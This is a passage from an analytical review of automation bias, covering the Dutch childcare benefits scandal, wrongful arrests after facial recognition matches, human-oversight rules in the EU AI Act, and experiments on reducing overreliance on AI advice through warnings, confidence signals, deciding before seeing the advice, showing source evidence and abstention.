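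Some parents came under suspicion through a risk model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning system that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Inaccuracy is a poor sign of fraud, because honest parents can also misreport their hours or income on a complicated form. Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports that one input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" and that, according to Amnesty, the model gave non-Dutch applicants higher risk scores.

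An official then reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty, these officials received no information about why a score was high. If they had known that nationality had raised a score, they could have discounted it or complained. Instead, they might reasonably have assumed that the model had found a problem in the family's finances.

Official inquiries confirmed the discrimination but also found causes unrelated to the model. In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that using nationality in the risk model was unlawful and discriminatory. That December, a parliamentary inquiry criticised ministers, officials, lawmakers and courts for violating basic principles of the rule of law. As the law was then interpreted, a family that had failed to pay or document a small part of its childcare costs could have to repay a whole year's benefit. The highest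 administrative court upheld this interpretation until 2019.

Politicians also demanded tougher enforcement after a 2013 scandal over benefit fraud by Bulgarian gangs, and the tax authorities' anti-fraud work had to recover enough money to justify its cost. Investigators sometimes stopped payments to all parents who used a suspected childcare agency, whatever the parents' scores.

The model influenced whose applications officials checked, and the law then determined how much a family owed for a mistake. A model without the nationality input would have chosen families for checks more fairly, but those families could still have faced ruinous bills. Even an official who distrusted every score would have had to demand full repayment after finding a minor error.

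Accounts differ on how much the model mattered. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), which answers common questions, calls the model a small but important part of the affair. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that a parliamentary inquiry found algorithms played a key part. Amnesty's description seems more accurate, given the harsh law and the investigations of whole agencies.

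The affair clearly combined a biased model with reviewers who did not know how it worked, but it is weaker evidence that officials trusted the scores too much. To show that, researchers would need to know how often officials cleared high-scoring families and how they treated similar applications without a score. Officials could have done the same damage without trusting the model if they feared missing a recovery target or believed that the law left them no choice.

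### How a facial recognition match becomes an arrest

Police use facial recognition software to compare a photograph, often a still from a security camera, with a database of known faces. The software converts each face into a list of numbers and looks for the most similar lists. It usually returns several candidates. Some face in the database will always be the closest match, even if the culprit's face is not there.

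Large databases make false matches likely even when the software is accurate. Suppose it wrongly matches a photograph with one stranger in 100,000. In a database of five million people, a search would produce about 50 false matches and at most one correct one. An officer who heard only that the software was "99.999% accurate" might think a match was almost certainly right.

Officers then sometimes show the candidate's photograph to a witness. Because the software chose this person for resembling the culprit, the witness may well make the same mistake. The witness's agreement is therefore only partly independent of the match, much as GPT-5.1's two assessments of a car could share an error.

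The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes a police investigation of an assault on a security guard near St. Louis. A detective built a case against Christopher Gatlin, one of the people facial recognition software had suggested, although local policy said that such results should not be the sole basis for any decision. Gatlin needed more than two years to clear his name. The Post examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". But even a very high score only measures how similar two faces look, which is different from the probability that they belong to the same person.

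The Washington Post identified eight wrongful arrests that followed facial recognition matches, and seven of those arrested were Black. Biased software may be part of the reason, because in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many facial recognition algorithms produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white faces. Police databases may also contain a disproportionate number of Black people, and police may use the software more in some neighbourhoods than in others, but eight cases are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

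ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports on Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. According to his complaint, the department's policy allowed officers to use matches only as leads. In November 2026, a federal judge let the case proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

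Another suit concerns a Tennessee woman named Lipps, who spent six months in jail. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake launches $10 million* (2026) reports that US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was looking after four young children. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*, reports her allegation that North Dakota police treated the match alone as sufficient grounds for arrest. Courts have not yet decided whether the claims in these suits are true.

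### Overtrust or poor police work

Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* interprets the Post's findings as a failure of police practice. Some evidence supports this interpretation. Slashdot's *Arrested by AI* (2025) quotes the Post's finding that police relied on problematic witness statements in six of the eight cases. Police also made wrongful arrests on weak evidence long before they had facial recognition, and an overworked detective might skip an alibi check as readily after an anonymous tip as after a match.

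But blaming the police doesn't rule out overtrust, because following a match without checking it is itself poor police practice. Unlike the Dutch officials, detectives were generally free to reject the model's suggestion, and some departments instructed them in policy to look for more evidence. So a lack of authority doesn't explain these arrests. The wording of the "100% match" report suggests that at least one officer took the software's output as fact. Researchers could help separate overtrust in the software from general carelessness by comparing how often detectives check alibis after a match and after a tip from a person.

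Training might address some of these mistakes. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) describes a suit over an arrest in Nevada that raises the question of what police officers learn about false matches. The case also involves a private security system. An officer who receives a match from a private business may not know which photographs the system searched or how similar two faces had to be to count as a match. But the officer can still check whether the suspect was elsewhere at the time without knowing anything about the software.

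### Why known cases can't give an error rate

ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial* describes one woman's arrest and counts at least 13 other people whom US police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested because of false matches. That number doesn't show how often officers overtrust the software, because nobody knows how many matches they have checked and discarded. When a detective discards a match because the person was in another state, no newspaper reports it, and correct matches don't lead to lawsuits for wrongful arrest. Case reports therefore make failures look like a larger share of all searches than they are.

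There may be many more failures than the list includes. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* summarises an earlier Post investigation, based on records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations in 15 states. The Post found that police were arresting people without telling them that facial recognition had been involved. Someone who doesn't know about the match can't challenge it or report it as a mistake.

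Records of ordinary decisions are also incomplete. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that technical faults like Allegheny County's are common but organisations rarely disclose them. A county that discloses its mistakes and lets researchers study them may also train its staff better than most. If so, judging other agencies by its workers' overrides would make those agencies look better than they are.

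The wrongful arrests that become public are the ones where the match is easiest to disprove. Osorio could show that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. A person who was at home alone that afternoon would have had a harder time proving it and might have accepted a plea bargain, in which case the court's records would list the match as a success.

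## Experiments on reducing overreliance

The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight as a safeguard for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

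The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They object that the Act makes the developer responsible for enabling reviewers to be aware of the bias, even though overreliance happens at the organisation using the system, which decides how reviewers work. The European Commission's *Article 26* does require that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier add that automation bias would be hard to prove, because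 for many decisions nobody can establish what the right answer was.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate. A second reviewer may also add little if both reviewers are comparing the same two similar faces.

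Knowing that an AI makes errors doesn't guarantee better decisions. In one of Vicente and Matute's earlier experiments with an invented disease, most people said they had noticed the AI's errors, yet many still copied them. Bonuses, feedback, AI training for physicians and the implicit association test have had mixed or unclear results. Other experiments have changed what users see or when they see it. Such changes can help people tell right advice from wrong, or they can make people reject more of both, which usually lowers accuracy if the model is right 90% of the time.

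### Warnings about errors

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings using the same invented disease. Participants again classified 60 tissue samples with help from a supposed AI, then 25 more on their own. The AI was wrong about all ten samples of one mixture, such as 40% dark and 60% light cells, and right about the rest.

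In Experiment 1, some of the 175 university students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read neither. In Experiment 2, all 198 participants read that AI recommendations can reduce human error. Half of them also read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. Experiment 3 repeated this with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI.

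The table shows how often each group misclassified the mixture that the AI got wrong. For comparison, it shows errors on the mirror-image mixture (60% dark cells instead of 40%, or the reverse), which the AI classified correctly.

| Experiment and group | AI on: mixture it got wrong | AI on: mirror-image mixture | AI off: mixture it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
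| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 1: no information | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| 2: warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| 3: warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| 3: warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 13% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from Experiment 1 that developers should emphasise how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right. The evidence for this is weak, because the gap between 13% and 20% could easily be due to chance. Only the "20% wrong" and no-information groups clearly differed, and only in the second half of the samples that the AI got wrong. Earlier research by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute cite, found that people accepted less advice after reading either an accuracy rate or an error rate, and that it didn't matter which.

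Knowing the error rate also wasn't enough to prevent overreliance. The students who had received no information followed the most wrong advice of the three groups, even though their estimate afterwards of the AI's error rate, 22%, was the closest to the true figure of 17%.

The general warning in Experiment 2 had a clearer effect. It cut errors on the misjudged mixture from 30% to 17%, while errors on the mirror-image mixture stayed at 6%, so people rejected more wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice. With the warning, 93% of people said they had noticed errors, up from 82%.

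But the same warning made little difference in Experiment 3, where the error rates with the AI on were 32% and 35%. The warning may have a modest effect, with the two results differing only by chance. Their average, weighted by sample size, is a reduction of about eight percentage points.

In Experiment 3, warned users still got the misjudged mixture wrong eight times as often as people who worked alone (32% against 4%). The AI did help with the mirror-image mixture, on which people working alone made the most errors. Over all 60 samples, though, people with the AI were wrong about 6% of the time, with or without the warning, compared with about 3% for people working alone.

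After the AI was turned off, warned users made errors on 15% of the samples it had misjudged, compared with 24% for unwarned users and 6% for people who had never used the AI. Only the unwarned users differed significantly from those who had never used it, so Vicente and Matute argue that the warning protected people from learning the AI's bias. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, and the test included a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Without that correction, the difference between 15% and 6% would have a p-value of about 0.04.

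The AI in these experiments was biased in the sense that all its errors fell on one type of case. The warnings didn't identify that type, but people could find it themselves because anyone who looked carefully could see which colour was more common. A warning can prompt people to use an ability they already have, but it can't do this for people who are unable to judge the case, which may be why the warning about fragile melanoma predictions didn't make laypeople trust them less.

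Warnings can also do harm when the model is fair. Vicente and Matute cite research by Gaba and colleagues in which people trusted a fair model less after reading that it might be biased. Putting the same warning on every system would not help people tell which ones to trust.

### A traffic light for each case

A signal that changes from case to case could show people which advice to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, describes a trial of such a signal with 72 physicians trained to use language models. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

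One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, plus a rating and a red, amber or green light for each case. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the physicians' reasoning.

Physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit may have been small. In the earlier Pakistani trial, flawed suggestions lowered scores by 14.0 points. If the two trials were comparable, a gain of 7.6 points would recover about half that loss.

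The overall score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it can't show whether the physicians got better at telling right advice from wrong. If the entire gain came from the three cases with wrong advice, physicians improved by about 15 points on those. But a green light may also have encouraged some physicians to use good advice they would otherwise have ignored. The benchmark figure and the traffic light were shown together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The light is the more likely cause of any improvement in telling right advice from wrong, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case.

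The main weakness of this remedy is that the signal came from other AI models. The researchers had planted the errors in this experiment. Other models are more likely to share the mistakes a model makes by itself, since developers train their models on much of the same text. In *HumanSightBench*, eight models all failed the same 461 items, and a traffic light based on any three of them might well have been green when the other five got those items wrong.

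An invented example shows how the traffic light could harm a group that many models misjudge. Suppose a model is wrong on ten of 100 patients. Six of these mistakes are unique to this model, and the other four come from a bias that all the models share against one group. Physicians without the light reject 40% of wrong advice, so they follow about 3.6 of the unique mistakes and 2.4 of the biased ones. With the light, they see red for the six unique mistakes and reject them, but see green for the four biased ones and accept them. Wrong decisions fall from six to four in total, but those about the disadvantaged group rise from 2.4 to four.

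Other experiments suggest that people respond to signals of an AI's reliability even when the signals are uninformative. In *Show me the evidence*, a fact-checking experiment, the AI was equally accurate whether it displayed high or low certainty, but participants used its prediction 62.6% of the time when certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low. In the used-car experiment, agreement between two assessments from the same model similarly made people reject less of its wrong advice.

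The physician trial didn't test a biased model. A harder test would include some errors that all three other models share, with physicians' results on those cases reported separately.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice, which they called cognitive forcing. Each design hid the advice until people had made their own decision, waited, or asked for it. Compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately, these designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

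People who decide before seeing the AI's advice can compare the two answers. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, which gives them a reason to look again. If the answers agree, the comparison doesn't prompt them to check, even though both may be wrong.

Many later experiments have made everyone decide before seeing the advice, usually so that the researchers could measure reliance. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, the drone operators identified each photograph before they heard the robot's opinion, yet they abandoned their answer in 58% to 67% of disagreements. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also answered first, but those who received no feedback went along with a consistently wrong chatbot 48% of the time. These figures show that a lot of overreliance can remain when people decide first, but they can't show how much deciding first helped, because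 neither project had a group that saw the advice immediately.

The technique may be least useful where the user and the model share a bias, as when recruiters review a model trained on their own past choices. Their first decisions will tend to match its advice, and they may take the agreement as confirmation. Users who start out unbiased may also pick up the model's bias. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment on faces, people always answered before seeing the AI's answer, but their first answers still drifted towards its bias, and by the end those answers were no longer an independent check on the AI.

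That experiment tested how people learn a bias, not whether deciding first prevents it. To test that, researchers could give all participants the same biased advice, half of them immediately and half only after making their own decision, then count how often each group followed right and wrong advice.

Recording first decisions also lets an organisation compare them with the final ones. If supervisors in Allegheny County recorded a decision before they saw the score and its default, the county would know how often the score changed their decisions, and for which families.

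### Showing the evidence

Developers can show people the material an answer is based on instead of asking them to rely on their own judgement. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people each reviewed eight claims from fact-checking websites, with an AI's verdict on each. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two documents the AI had used, then choose to use its verdict or do more research.

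Participants used 73.4% of the right predictions and 35.7% of the wrong ones. This gap of about 38 points is much larger than the 6 to 13 points in the main conditions of Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments. But participants here could ask for more research without penalty, whereas the people solving puzzles had to give an answer. Everyone could also open the documents, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference was due to the evidence.

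The experiment does suggest that people will read evidence if it is easy to reach. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, people opened links to a chatbot's sources in only 22% to 28% of cases. They still overrelied less when the chatbot gave sources, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing where the information was from.

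Written explanations seem to have replaced some of the participants' reading of the documents. When the AI gave only its verdict and its certainty, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% when it also gave an explanation. The explanations made no clear difference to how often people used right or wrong predictions, but people who read a summary instead of the documents are less likely to notice if it misrepresents them.

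*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed display with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. In each of two tasks, participants had about 20 minutes to edit a 300-word AI-written text about four papers on Mars exploration. In one task, they could ask a chatbot questions and click on its citations to see the original passages. In the other, the display also split the chatbot's answers into claims, matched claims with evidence from the papers, and marked unsupported claims and points the answers had left out.

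The detailed display lowered average trust in the AI from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale. Reliance hardly changed, at 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with the detailed display. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that people had too little time and attention left to act on their doubts. Participants also found the detailed display less usable.

The researchers measured reliance by the similarity between the AI's draft and the edited text, where 1 means that the participant changed nothing of substance. This measure doesn't distinguish corrections from other edits. Someone who corrected the only false claim in a draft would score close to 1, as would someone who accepted the entire draft. Someone who rewrote accurate sentences would score much lower. The result shows that people didn't edit more, but they may still have corrected more errors. To measure overreliance, the researchers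 would have had to count how many of the draft's errors remained in the edited text.

Neither experiment used a model with a systematic bias. Evidence could expose some biases, such as a chatbot repeatedly misreporting what documents say about one group. It would help less where the evidence has the same flaw as the model. A judge who checks a high risk score against the defendant's record will find the arrests that produced the score, but not how heavily the police patrolled the neighbourhood.

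Good evidence doesn't guarantee good decisions either, since biased predictions misled clinicians who had the patients' X-rays and records in front of them.

### AI models that abstain

A model that withholds advice that is likely to be wrong reduces overreliance without relying on the user's judgement, because people can't follow advice they never receive. Withholding some advice may also change how people treat the advice they do receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this second effect with 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance. Each decision had two good options and several poor ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice, but never learned which options were good.

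The AI gave one group advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when it was likely to help, and it displayed "No advice available" for two of the middle four decisions. On the last two decisions, everyone received advice to switch to a good option. The table shows how often participants switched. "Experts" are the 30% of participants who rated their own financial skill highest.

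| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

When the AI sometimes abstained from giving advice, self-rated experts became more willing to accept the advice it did give, relative to everyone else (p = 0.016 after adjustment). Acceptance dropped among everyone else, but that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that experts find it tiring to keep comparing advice with their own opinion, and that occasionally getting no advice gives them a rest. Another possibility is that constant advice annoyed them, since the AI that never abstained recommended a different good option even to people who had already made a good choice.

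Accepting more advice doesn't always improve decisions, since someone who switched from one good option to the other gained nothing. However, an exploratory analysis suggests that abstention led self-rated experts to accept more advice that did improve their decisions. The AI never gave bad advice, so the experiment can't show whether abstention helps people tell right advice from wrong. If abstention makes experts less critical in general, they might follow more of the wrong advice the AI still gives.

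Participants had reason to think that the AI withheld advice when it had nothing useful to add, but the researchers chose at random when it would abstain. Users of a real system could make the same mistaken inference. If a model abstains on the wrong cases, abstaining makes the rest of its advice look more reliable than it is.

Abstention could in principle reduce reliance on a biased model only where it performs poorly, which warnings fail to do. If the lopsided model abstained for everyone in group B, users who could judge those cases with 80% accuracy would regain the 30 correct decisions they lose by always deferring to it, even if they didn't know the model was biased.

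This depends on how the developer decides when the model should abstain. A common method is to withhold answers when the model's confidence is low, but a biased model can be wrong even when its confidence is high. The model that treated old age as a sign of pneumonia gave high scores to everyone aged 80 or over, so a rule based on its confidence would have let those scores through. To make the lopsided model abstain for group B, its developer would first have to count its errors by group, using labels that were accurate for both groups.
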